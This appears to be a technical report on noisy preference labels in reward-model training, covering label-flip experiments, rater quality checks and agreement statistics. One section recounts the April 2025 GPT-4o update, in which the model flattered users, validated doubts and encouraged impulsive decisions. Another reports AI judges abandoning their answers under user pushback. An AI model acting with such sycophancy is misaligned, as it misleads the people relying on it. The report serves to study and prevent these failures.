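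*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model which preserves the true order of responses is enough to improve a language model over its starting point. The paper's guarantee for noisy labels assumes error rates below 50%. One of its examples, a rater who always prefers GPT-4's response to an older model's, breaks that assumption because the rater is wrong every time the older model did better.

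Experiments also show that the direction of errors matters. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated preferences with a known true direction and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. They fitted the usual preference formula and measured the angle between the learned direction and the true one. The average angle error was 0.15 with perfect labels, 0.38 with random flips, and 0.59 when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference.

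Methods designed for random noise may fail on errors of this kind. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped labels according to response length to create a bias towards shorter answers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Once the flip rate reached 20%, a DPO variant built to withstand noisy labels was less accurate than ordinary DPO.

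### Wu's corrupted reward models

Wu measured how differently accuracy and score gaps change when training labels are wrong. Wu took 160,800 training pairs from a public Anthropic dataset and randomly flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on each version and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

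Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, flipping 20% lowered it by 2.5, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. Its accuracy fell to chance, a loss of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much sooner, halving at a flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

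The formula for random flips predicts that the gap halves when about 15% of labels are flipped for very clear pairs, and 25% for close ones. The smaller model's result falls within this range, but the larger model's does not. Wu suggests that larger models withstand more corruption, but there are only two models and they differ in design, so it is hard to tell whether size is the reason. Alternatively, one pass through the data may not have brought the larger model's scores to the values the formula assumes.

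The small loss of accuracy also hides larger changes in how the model ranks pairs. After 10% corruption, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Accuracy fell by a net 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen without corruption, since two clean models trained from different random starting points also disagree.

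Random flips weakened the reward model's scores and also raised their correlation with response length, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. At 50%, the reward model still ranked responses partly by length (a rank correlation of 0.39), although its labels contained no preference for length or anything else. As the real signal fades, any bias the model already has makes up more of the score.

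Wu then flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs where one response was most clearly better, which left the signal largely intact, whereas flipping the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. Flipping the close pairs made the smaller model rank 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, almost as many as after 50% random corruption (44%). This is surprising because confusing two nearly equal responses should matter less than choosing a clearly worse one. Wu's explanation is that the reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs.

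An earlier study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), found no such difference. It compared random flips with errors that were more common on close pairs, and the two did similar harm at the same overall error rate. The experiments' designs probably explain the different results. In Gao et al., labels on very close pairs were at worst random, while Wu reversed every label in the closest group, so training on those pairs consistently favored the wrong response. Tired raters who guess on close pairs make errors like those in Gao et al., while raters who judge close pairs by length make errors closer to Wu's, though they will still be right some of the time.

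### Rising scores without improvement

To test whether corrupted labels would also worsen the responses people receive, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model selected the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and a clean reward model, trained on the unflipped labels, scored the selected response. Selecting with the clean model raised that score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was practically zero at 50%, where the selected responses were no better than random ones.

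With every corrupted reward model, the score of the top-scoring candidate still rose as the number of candidates grew. This was almost inevitable, because the maximum of a larger set of numbers tends to be higher even when the numbers are noise. If scores are random and follow a bell curve, the highest of 64 will be about 2.3 standard deviations above average. A developer who tracks the reward model's own scores during training can therefore see them rise steadily even when the responses aren't improving.

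The judge in this test was itself a reward model trained on imperfect human labels. The test also only picked responses from a list, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives a language model many more chances to find responses that a faulty reward model overrates, so the harm could be larger, but Wu did not test this.

### Tests that revealed the corruption

Two statistical tests did find the corruption, but both needed a clean baseline. McNemar's test compares a clean and a suspect reward model on the same test pairs, counting only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. With 10% corruption, about 522 pairs went from right to wrong and 445 from wrong to right. If the two models were equally good, a difference this large would arise about once in 75 tries. Across Wu's comparisons, the test detected 10% corruption 64% of the time and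 20% corruption every time.

A second test compared groups of five models trained from different random starting points and detected even 10% corruption. Training several models averages out random variation between runs, but it multiplies the compute required.

Few developers have a matching clean model. An old reward model is not enough by itself, because it was trained on different prompts and responses as well as different labels. Both tests show only that two models differ, and a deliberate change in the instructions could make them differ just as much. The average score gap is easier to track, but it is comparable over time only on a fixed set of pairs, because newer responses tend to be harder to tell apart.

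Knowing that a dataset contains flipped labels doesn't identify them. Luo and colleagues derived the best possible error rate for deciding whether a single label is flipped, assuming that the true scores are known and that flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand:

1 / (1 + e^|d|), where d is the true difference in score and e here is the base of natural logarithms

Even this ideal test is wrong 20% of the time when the true lead is 1.39 points. When the lead is 0.2 points, the error rate rises to 45%, barely better than guessing. With one label per pair, individual mistakes on close pairs are therefore almost impossible to find.

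### Why reward models seemed robust

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained four models on four public datasets with randomly flipped labels and reported that reward models were largely unaffected until 30–40% of labels were flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar tolerance. A reward model trained with 25% random corruption scored 0.804 on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 0.532 for one trained entirely on random labels.

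This is consistent with Wu's findings, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities gathered around 50% as the noise increased. The reward models became less certain without reversing most of their preferences, as the formula for random flips predicts.

With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% that kept 78.9% of it would be right on about 55% of pairs, so it would have lost roughly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

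Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual results, can appear to improve when labels get worse. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. A useless model that predicts 50% for every pair has no calibration error when the order of the responses is shuffled.

Estimates of how much bad labels harm the finished language model depend heavily on what it is compared with. Gao and colleagues compared trained models with their own starting point and found that training still helped at a noise rate of 45%. Luo and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the same model trained on the unflipped labels. They trained with DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and compared the two models' responses.

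| What the study measured | Study | Effect of random flips |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy | Shen and colleagues | 79–95% of peak accuracy kept at 30% flips |
| Average gap between scores | Wu | Halved at 16% or 33% flips |
| Win rate against the starting model | Gao and colleagues | Under 10 points lost for each extra 10% of flips below 30%; 20–30 points above 40% |
| Win rate against the model trained on unflipped labels | Luo and colleagues | 45.9% at 10% flips, 41.7% at 20%, 34.5% at 30% (50% would mean no harm) |

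A developer could truthfully report that training on labels with 30% flipped beats no training, and still ship a model that loses about two in three comparisons to one trained on the unflipped labels. These figures come from Luo and colleagues, who tested one small model with an AI judge, so the exact size of the loss may differ in other settings.

In all these experiments, the flips came on top of errors already in the data. Gao and colleagues list published estimates that 20–40% of preference labels disagree with a more trusted judgment. Random flips correct some existing errors, so if 25% of labels are already wrong, flipping a random 10% of all labels brings the total to 30%, not 35%.

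### Test labels from the same raters

Wu and Shen and colleagues could measure how little accuracy fell because they knew which labels they had flipped. A developer usually sets aside part of each new batch as a test set, so if the labels in a batch have degraded, the test labels have too.

If test labels are also flipped at random, the measured accuracy falls further. A reward model that is right on a share a of correctly labelled pairs will match 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(a − 0.5) of the labels after a share e of them is flipped. Wu's smaller model started at about 67%. If 10% of the test labels had been flipped too, its measured accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points instead of 0.9. But accuracy on a new batch can fall even when the raters haven't changed, as apparently happened in Meta's social chat project.

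Shared drift may not lower a reward model's test accuracy. For the team whose preference moved from 62% for the more accurate response to 62% for the warmer one, a reward model trained before the change picks the accurate response and matches 62% of that period's test labels. One trained afterwards picks the warmer response and also matches 62% of the test labels from its own period, but it would match only 38% of labels given under the original standard.

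Measured accuracy can even rise while the reward model gets worse at predicting people's choices. Suppose a reward model matches 70% of careful raters' choices, and then a fifth of the labels start coming from a chatbot, whose choices are more predictable. If the reward model now matches 85% of the chatbot's choices but only 68% of the careful raters', its overall accuracy rises to 71.4%. A larger test set from the same source would estimate this misleading figure more precisely, but would not correct it.

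### Would raters notice a wrong label?

Even if the metrics miss a fault, raters might object when they see their own choices recorded wrongly. Wu tested this with 50 people recruited through Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. On four trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice.

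Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported (95% confidence interval 86–94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

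| Justification for a swapped choice | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
| Described the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either response | 35.5% |

Not all of these people were fooled. Those who described their real choice may have been writing from memory without reading the page closely. Others may have noticed and said nothing. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The page showed only one response, which made the swap harder to spot than on a screen that shows both.

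The 91% suggests that a software fault that reversed labels could go unreported for a long time, and that asking raters to explain a recorded choice is a weak check on whether it was recorded correctly. It isn't an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the participants had chosen. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on just 56.1% of pairs, which is a more direct sign of noisy labels.

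AI judges had a different weakness, which was that a follow-up message could change their answers. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between responses and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some relied on rereading their own reasoning to catch it. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer contained only a choice and no reasons, it accepted the claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When the experimenter instead stated the model's choice correctly but argued for the other response, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. The fifteen models are older or smaller than today's best, which may behave differently. But a judge that switches this easily can't confirm its own labels if the question hints at the desired answer.

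### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented failure of this kind in a commercial product involved feedback from users rather than paid raters. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

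The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the errors in the new signal tended to reward agreeableness. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

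Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared tasks, were generally positive before release, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who received the new version seemed to like it. That test had much the same flaw as a test set taken from degraded labels, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. An overly agreeable model was therefore likely to do well.

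Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive test results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

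OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. The company had given more weight to a kind of feedback that measured something different from what it wanted, and the users giving that feedback had not necessarily become worse judges. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

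## Checking raters with known answers and repeated items

A fall in label quality can leave a reward model's measured accuracy unchanged, so a developer also needs to test the raters directly. A *known-answer item* is a task with a trusted label, mixed into ordinary work to measure a rater's accuracy. A *repeated item* is a task that a rater gets again without being told, to measure consistency. Known-answer items require someone to decide which response is better, which is awkward when the task is to express a preference. Repeated items avoid that problem, but they don't reveal whether a rater is consistently wrong.

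### Choosing known-answer items

A useful known-answer item has an answer that almost everyone would give after reading both responses. A formula from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explains why. Suppose a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. If careful raters prefer response A with probability p, and the expert who supplies the trusted label prefers it with probability q, then

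P(rater matches expert) = 0.5 + 2η(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5)

When p and q are both 70%, a rater who is always careful matches the expert 58% of the time, and a rater who is careful 80% of the time matches the expert 56.4% of the time. Telling these raters apart takes about 5,900 pairs at the error rates used in the next part. When p and q are both 98%, the match rates are 96% and 87%, and 43 pairs are enough. Real preference data contain many close pairs. For three of the four public datasets in the paper, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 ordinary pairs per rater.

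A reward model can help find pairs with a clear right answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) selected the pairs on which a reward model was most certain, and suggested that experts discard the doubtful ones. On most of six preference datasets, the model matched the human label for over 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth. However, a reward model trained on old labels will favour pairs that fit the old standard. If it scores long responses higher, the longer response will usually be the right answer, and a rater can pass by choosing it without reading. The experts therefore need to include pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse.

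To produce the trusted labels, a developer can follow a procedure like that of *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants apply a user's stored preferences appropriately. Three people labelled each case without seeing the authors' labels, and the authors kept only unanimous cases. If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they agree on 52% of two-way choices, and 98% of those answers are right. The calculation does not hold if all three share a bias.

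Known-answer items should also look like ordinary work. In the golden-questions study, some of the 90 Prolific participants got real preference pairs with clear answers, while others got obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Passing the real pairs predicted accuracy on the remaining work better than passing the obvious checks did.

Many projects use known answers only to decide whom to hire. For *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shoppers' intentions, workers had to score above 75% on at least 20 questions, and only 11 of 300 candidates passed all the screening. A 20-question test is noisy, since someone with a true accuracy of 70% would have a 24% chance of scoring above 75%. Testing only at hiring also can't detect a later decline. In object-labelling tasks, *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* found that testing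 people both at the start and regularly afterwards sustained quality better than either alone.

### How many items it takes

Suppose a rater normally gets 90% of known-answer items right, and the developer wants to notice a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rater hasn't changed and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if accuracy has fallen. The normal approximation, which NIST's *Sample sizes required* uses in its guidance on testing proportions, gives

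n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the normal accuracy and p₁ the lower one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. Here n = [(0.493 + 0.337) / 0.1]² = 68.9, or 69 items. The approximation is slightly optimistic. If the developer raises an alarm at 12 or more mistakes in 69, it will flag 4% of unchanged raters and 75% of those whose accuracy has fallen to 80%.

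Smaller declines take many more items to detect. The table assumes a rater who makes 1,000 labels a week at $0.50 each, including 50 for known-answer items.

| Fall in accuracy | Items needed | Pay for those labels | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | $34.50 | 1.4 weeks |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | $126.50 | 5 weeks |
| 90% to 88% | 1,471 | $735.50 | 29 weeks |

These figures are for one rater and leave out the experts' time. They assume the developer already knows the rater's normal accuracy. If the developer has to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, detecting a ten-point fall takes about 157 items in each period. Testing 100 unchanged raters once will produce about five false alarms, and testing them every week calls for sequential methods.

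Detecting a fall across the whole team requires far fewer answers from each rater than detecting one in a single rater. If 100 raters all decline together, 253 answers from the team, or about three per rater, are enough to reveal a five-point fall. The answers need to cover many different pairs, because raters tend to make the same mistakes on the same pair.

### A fixed set in every batch

Accuracy on known-answer items can fall because newer items are harder. A *fixed reference set*, pairs that raters judge in every batch, helps distinguish this from a change in the raters. In the earlier example, a larger share of close pairs lowered a team's accuracy from 82.5% to 75% although the raters were as good as before. On a fixed set, that team would still have scored 82.5%. If its score on the fixed set had fallen by three points, the raters would probably account for about three of the 7.5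 points and the harder items for the rest. This assumes that the instructions and screen stayed the same and that the raters declined equally on old and new pairs.

Raters remember pairs they have already judged. A developer can reduce this problem by dividing, say, 400 pairs at random into four blocks and the raters into four groups. Each group judges one block per batch, and the groups rotate blocks between batches. Together, the raters judge all 400 pairs in every batch, but no rater sees a pair twice until the fifth batch. Turnover complicates comparisons between batches, so the developer should also calculate the result for only the raters who were present throughout.

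The reference set should include close pairs that have no trusted answer. A team that starts to favour warmth over accuracy may still get every clear pair right, but it will choose the warmer response more often on close pairs. The developer can measure that increase without knowing which response is right.

A fixed set of pairs also becomes less useful as the model changes, because results on an early model's responses may not show much about how raters judge a later model's. The developer can add newer pairs gradually and use old and new ones together for at least one batch, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of the new pairs for a change in the raters.

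### Asking the same question twice

With repeated items, a rater can disagree with every expert and still pass by making the same choice again. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes repeated items for this reason, and models the chance of a matching choice as

P(same choice) = 0.5 + η(1 − δ) / 2

Here δ is the chance that even a careful rater answers the repeat at random. If δ is 10%, a rater who is careful on 95% of pairs gives the same answer on 92.8% of repeats, and one who is careful on 80% does so on 86%. Telling these raters apart takes about 114 repeats and no expert time.

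The result depends on δ staying small and steady, which is doubtful for close pairs. If a rater chooses A 60% of the time and each choice is independent, the rater will make the same choice twice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the rater chooses A 95% of the time, that figure rises to 90.5%. As a model improves and its responses become harder to tell apart, consistency can therefore fall even if raters are as careful as before.

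Repeated items also fail to expose some bad habits. A rater who always picks the longer response will choose the same response every time. So will a rater who always picks the response on the left, unless the sides are swapped, in which case every choice will change. A developer should therefore swap the sides on half of the repeats and compare the results with the other half.

To detect a change in a rater's standard, the developer needs the rater to rejudge pairs first judged before the change. If both judgments come after the rater has settled into the new standard, both follow it and the drift doesn't show. The direction of the changed answers matters as much as their number. Suppose 20 of 100 choices differ after three months. If the rater is just inconsistent, about ten should move towards the warmer response and about ten away from it. If 18 move towards it, chance is an unlikely explanation,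 because it would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 2,500 tries.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, in a different session where possible and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify a rater who answers at random but not to measure a modest decline. If a rater makes the same choice on 16 of 20 repeats, their true consistency rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%.

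### Does removing inconsistent raters correct the data?

Neither dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings had planned repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had both the same prompt and the same response. In the others, the rater may have liked one response more. They examined the 44 pairs in which the model was also the same, and judged that 25 concerned material on which nobody would have a real preference, such as a greeting. In four, the rater had apparently misread or misunderstood something, for example by giving 91 out of 100 to a response that just repeated the prompt. Because all 44 pairs were selected for being inconsistent, they can't be used to estimate how often raters are inconsistent on identical items.

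PluriHarms contained no identical items, so the study used seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent in meaning. On those, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. Some of this may reflect real differences between the prompts, since the average harm scores in one of the three pairs, about tampering with a nuclear reactor, were 79.6 and 64.7.

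The paper's headline figures for PluriHarms are that 18.6% of majority verdicts reversed and mean ratings shifted by 13 points. Both overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The 13 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

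In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) counted how many verdicts changed when they removed half of the raters. They repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view of whether a prompt scored above 50 for harm. Compared with draws from all the raters, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and removing the more consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, so it also includes the effect of removing the consistent raters. The researchers chose prompts that people disagree about, so a small shift in the mean could reverse many verdicts. Removing a random half of the raters would have shown how many reversals to expect by chance.

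The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. The researchers compared the spread of each rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with the spread of a random selection of the same rater's scores, rather than using repeated items. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt about 90 counts as consistent, while one who scores five such prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some ask for help and others ask for methods counts as inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores next week. The filter may therefore favour people who judge by topic over people who judge each case.

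Removing inconsistent raters could still correct the data if their lenient scores came from careless reading, but the evidence for this is weak. Li and colleagues found that raters' education and experience of toxic content helped explain their disagreements, which suggests that some disagreements reflect real differences in outlook. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so their filter doesn't obviously exclude a particular social group, but it does exclude a point of view, because less consistent raters were more lenient (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and harm scores). Inconsistency also varied much more between themes than between raters (variances of 0.036 and 0.008), so clearer instructions for the themes with the most inconsistency might help more than removing people.

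A fairer test would ask the lenient raters to judge exactly the same items again, with time to reread them and explain their scores. If the raters become stricter, their original scores were probably mistakes. If they give the same scores, removing them discards a legitimate view and could make a model overcautious. Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle whether filtering improves the reward model.

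### Easy, familiar and outdated checks

Clear pairs are efficient for catching raters who guess, but they can't reveal a decline that affects only close pairs. A tired rater might fall from 65% to 50% on close pairs, which is no better than chance, and still get 90% of clear ones right. In CIFAR-10H, too, some workers passed their checks while their accuracy was falling. A developer also needs some harder items, with answers that experts can defend by pointing to a specific error in the worse response.

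Raters can also learn to recognise the checks. A rater who gets 50 known-answer items a week will finish a set of 100 in two weeks, and avoiding repeats for six months takes 1,300 items. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that colluding workers can exploit the limited size of such sets. If accuracy stays high on old items but falls on new ones of similar difficulty, raters probably recognise the old ones. Raters who get a bonus for reaching a pass mark may put in just enough effort to pass. The golden-questions researchers proved that, under such a bonus, adding items improves the test's reliability much more slowly than ordinary statistics would predict.

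Trusted labels go out of date when facts or instructions change. Suppose new instructions reverse the right answer on 10 of 100 known-answer items, but nobody updates the labels. A rater who follows the new instructions correctly 90% of the time will score only 82% (81 of the 90 unchanged items, plus one of the ten reversed items). A rater who follows the old instructions equally well will still score 90%. The developer might then retrain or dismiss the wrong person. A sudden fall on the same few items among previously reliable raters suggests that the labels need review. Experts should also recheck the labels whenever the instructions change.

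### AI systems that pass

Attention checks were designed to catch people who don't read the questions, so an AI system that reads everything can pass them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a synthetic survey respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. The respondent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since surpassed. Researchers still rely on these checks; in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 19 of the 31 researchers who had taken precautions against AI-written answers had used them.

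Westwood showed what an AI system can do but didn't measure how often people use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that the threat was overstated. One of them works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. The best evidence on prevalence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on people they had met in person and on AI agents, and kept the five that separated the two groups well. Of the in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Across seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly higher than the in-person figure, to 41% on a service that recruits from Mechanical Turk.

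Zhang and colleagues found that agents built without knowledge of the tests always failed them. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. That cost might not deter someone doing better-paid work rating model responses. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests so that nobody can prepare for them. They also warn that their tests may miss people who consult a chatbot about their answers, as many raters probably do.

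In preference data, correct answers to known-answer items are especially weak evidence that a person did the work. Developers choose pairs with clear answers, sometimes with a reward model's help, and a good chatbot is most likely to get those pairs right. Suppose careful raters score 90% and a chatbot scores 97%. If a fifth of the raters start using the chatbot to do their work, the developer will see average accuracy rise to 91.4%.

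## Monitoring agreement between raters

A developer can also compare raters with one another. This requires some items to be labelled by more than one person, but it doesn't require an expert or a trusted answer. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI collected a single label for most comparisons but drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool, partly to measure agreement.

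*Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. With three or more raters, it is the average over every pair of raters, so a two-to-one split counts as 33%.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who toss a coin to choose between two responses will agree half the time. Most agreement coefficients subtract this:

coefficient = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate pₑ. In the table, K is the number of possible labels and πₖ is the share of all ratings that use label k.

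| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Σ uₖvₖ, where uₖ and vₖ are the two raters' own shares of label k | The same two raters on every item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Σ πₖ² | Raters from a larger pool, with equally many labels on each item |
| Gwet's AC1 | Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1) | Unordered labels, one of which is much more common |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled randomly among the items. Alpha can handle ordered scales, and because it allows for missing labels and any number of raters, it suits a long campaign in which raters come and go. For graded choices such as "slightly better" and "much better", developers often use a weighted kappa. With quadratic weights, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

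Correcting for chance adds almost no information when raters choose between two responses shown in random order. They pick each side about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the raw agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Raw agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, which matches the formula.

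Kappa depends on how the developer records each choice. Suppose raters agree on 72% of pairs and choose a newer model's response over an older model's 80% of the time. If the label is "left" or "right", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.44. If the label is "newer" or "older", chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.13, even though the raters' choices are the same.

### Harm labels

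Unbalanced labels are a bigger problem when raters mark single responses as harmful or harmless, because most responses are harmless and shuffling can't balance them. Suppose two raters label 1,000 responses and agree on 850. If each rater calls half of them harmful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If each calls only 125 harmful, chance agreement rises to 78.1% (0.875² + 0.125²) and kappa falls to 0.31.

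Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. In the unbalanced case, kappa is low because the raters often disagree about which responses are harmful. Both flag the same 50 responses, but each flags another 75 that the other passes, so when one rater flags a response, the other also flags it only 40% of the time.

Raters can agree on most items and still have a kappa near zero when almost every item gets the same label. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 clinical trials. Two raters agreed about 89% of the time on whether a trial randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was only 0.04 because nearly every trial randomised individuals. (The paper gives the agreement as 84%, which appears to be the share of trials on which all three agreed.) The labels for whether a trial was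 of good quality were more balanced, and 87% agreement gave a kappa of 0.74. Two people who checked material for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI assistants use remembered preferences, agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments. The agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was slightly negative.

Zec and colleagues found AC1 values of 0.88 and 0.75 for their two questions and suggest always using AC1. That seems unwise for harm labels. If two raters each flag 5% of responses and never flag the same one, they agree on 90% of responses and AC1 is 0.89. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes the same behaviour when all the agreement falls in one category. Kappa is −0.05 for the two raters in the example, which better reflects that they never flagged the same response.

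Kappa and AC1 both change when harmful responses become rarer, even if the raters are just as accurate as before. Suppose raters judge harmful and harmless responses correctly 90% of the time, and training cuts the harmful share from 30% to 5%. Raw agreement stays at 82%, but kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.25 and AC1 rises from 0.67 to 0.76. Either shift could be mistaken for a change in the quality of the raters' judgments.

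A developer can avoid much of this confusion by also reporting how often a second rater repeats the first rater's "harmful" label. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* similarly advises checking kappa for each category. The familiar verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, are little help. Their inventors acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) add in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that the labels don't apply to AC1, and that researchers can't reliably compare kappa values between studies.

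### From agreement to accuracy

If two raters are each right with probability a and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)²

Raters who are 80% accurate agree on 68% of pairs, and raters who are 70% accurate agree on 58%. Solving the formula for accuracy gives a = 0.5 + √((P(agree) − 0.5) / 2), so 72% agreement implies an accuracy of about 83%.

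Agreement is much more sensitive to decline on clear pairs than on close ones. If accuracy on clear pairs falls from 90% to 80%, agreement falls from 82% to 68%. If accuracy on close pairs falls from 65% to 55%, agreement falls only from 54.5% to 50.5%. With the error rates used earlier for known-answer items, a developer would need about 54 doubly labelled pairs to detect the first drop and about 960 to detect the second.

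The formula assumes that every pair has a right answer and that raters don't influence each other. If they do, the result can change drastically. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on 65–80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% after discussing them. The formula converts 95% agreement to 97% accuracy. Discussion probably corrected some mistakes, but people also give way to confident colleagues, and either one raises agreement.

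### Agreement that hides a decline

Copying from an AI system also raises agreement without raising accuracy. Suppose raters are 80% accurate, and 30% of them start to copy one AI system that is also 80% accurate and whose errors are independent of the other raters' errors. Pairs of copiers always agree, and they make up 9% of all pairs (0.3²). The other 91% still agree 68% of the time, so overall agreement rises from 68% to about 71% (0.09 + 0.91 × 0.68).

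| Situation | Average accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All raters work independently | 80% | 68% |
| 30% copy the AI system | 80% | 71% |
| 30% copy, and the others slip to 75% accuracy | 76.5% | 67% |
| Nobody copies, and all slip to 75% accuracy | 75% | 62.5% |

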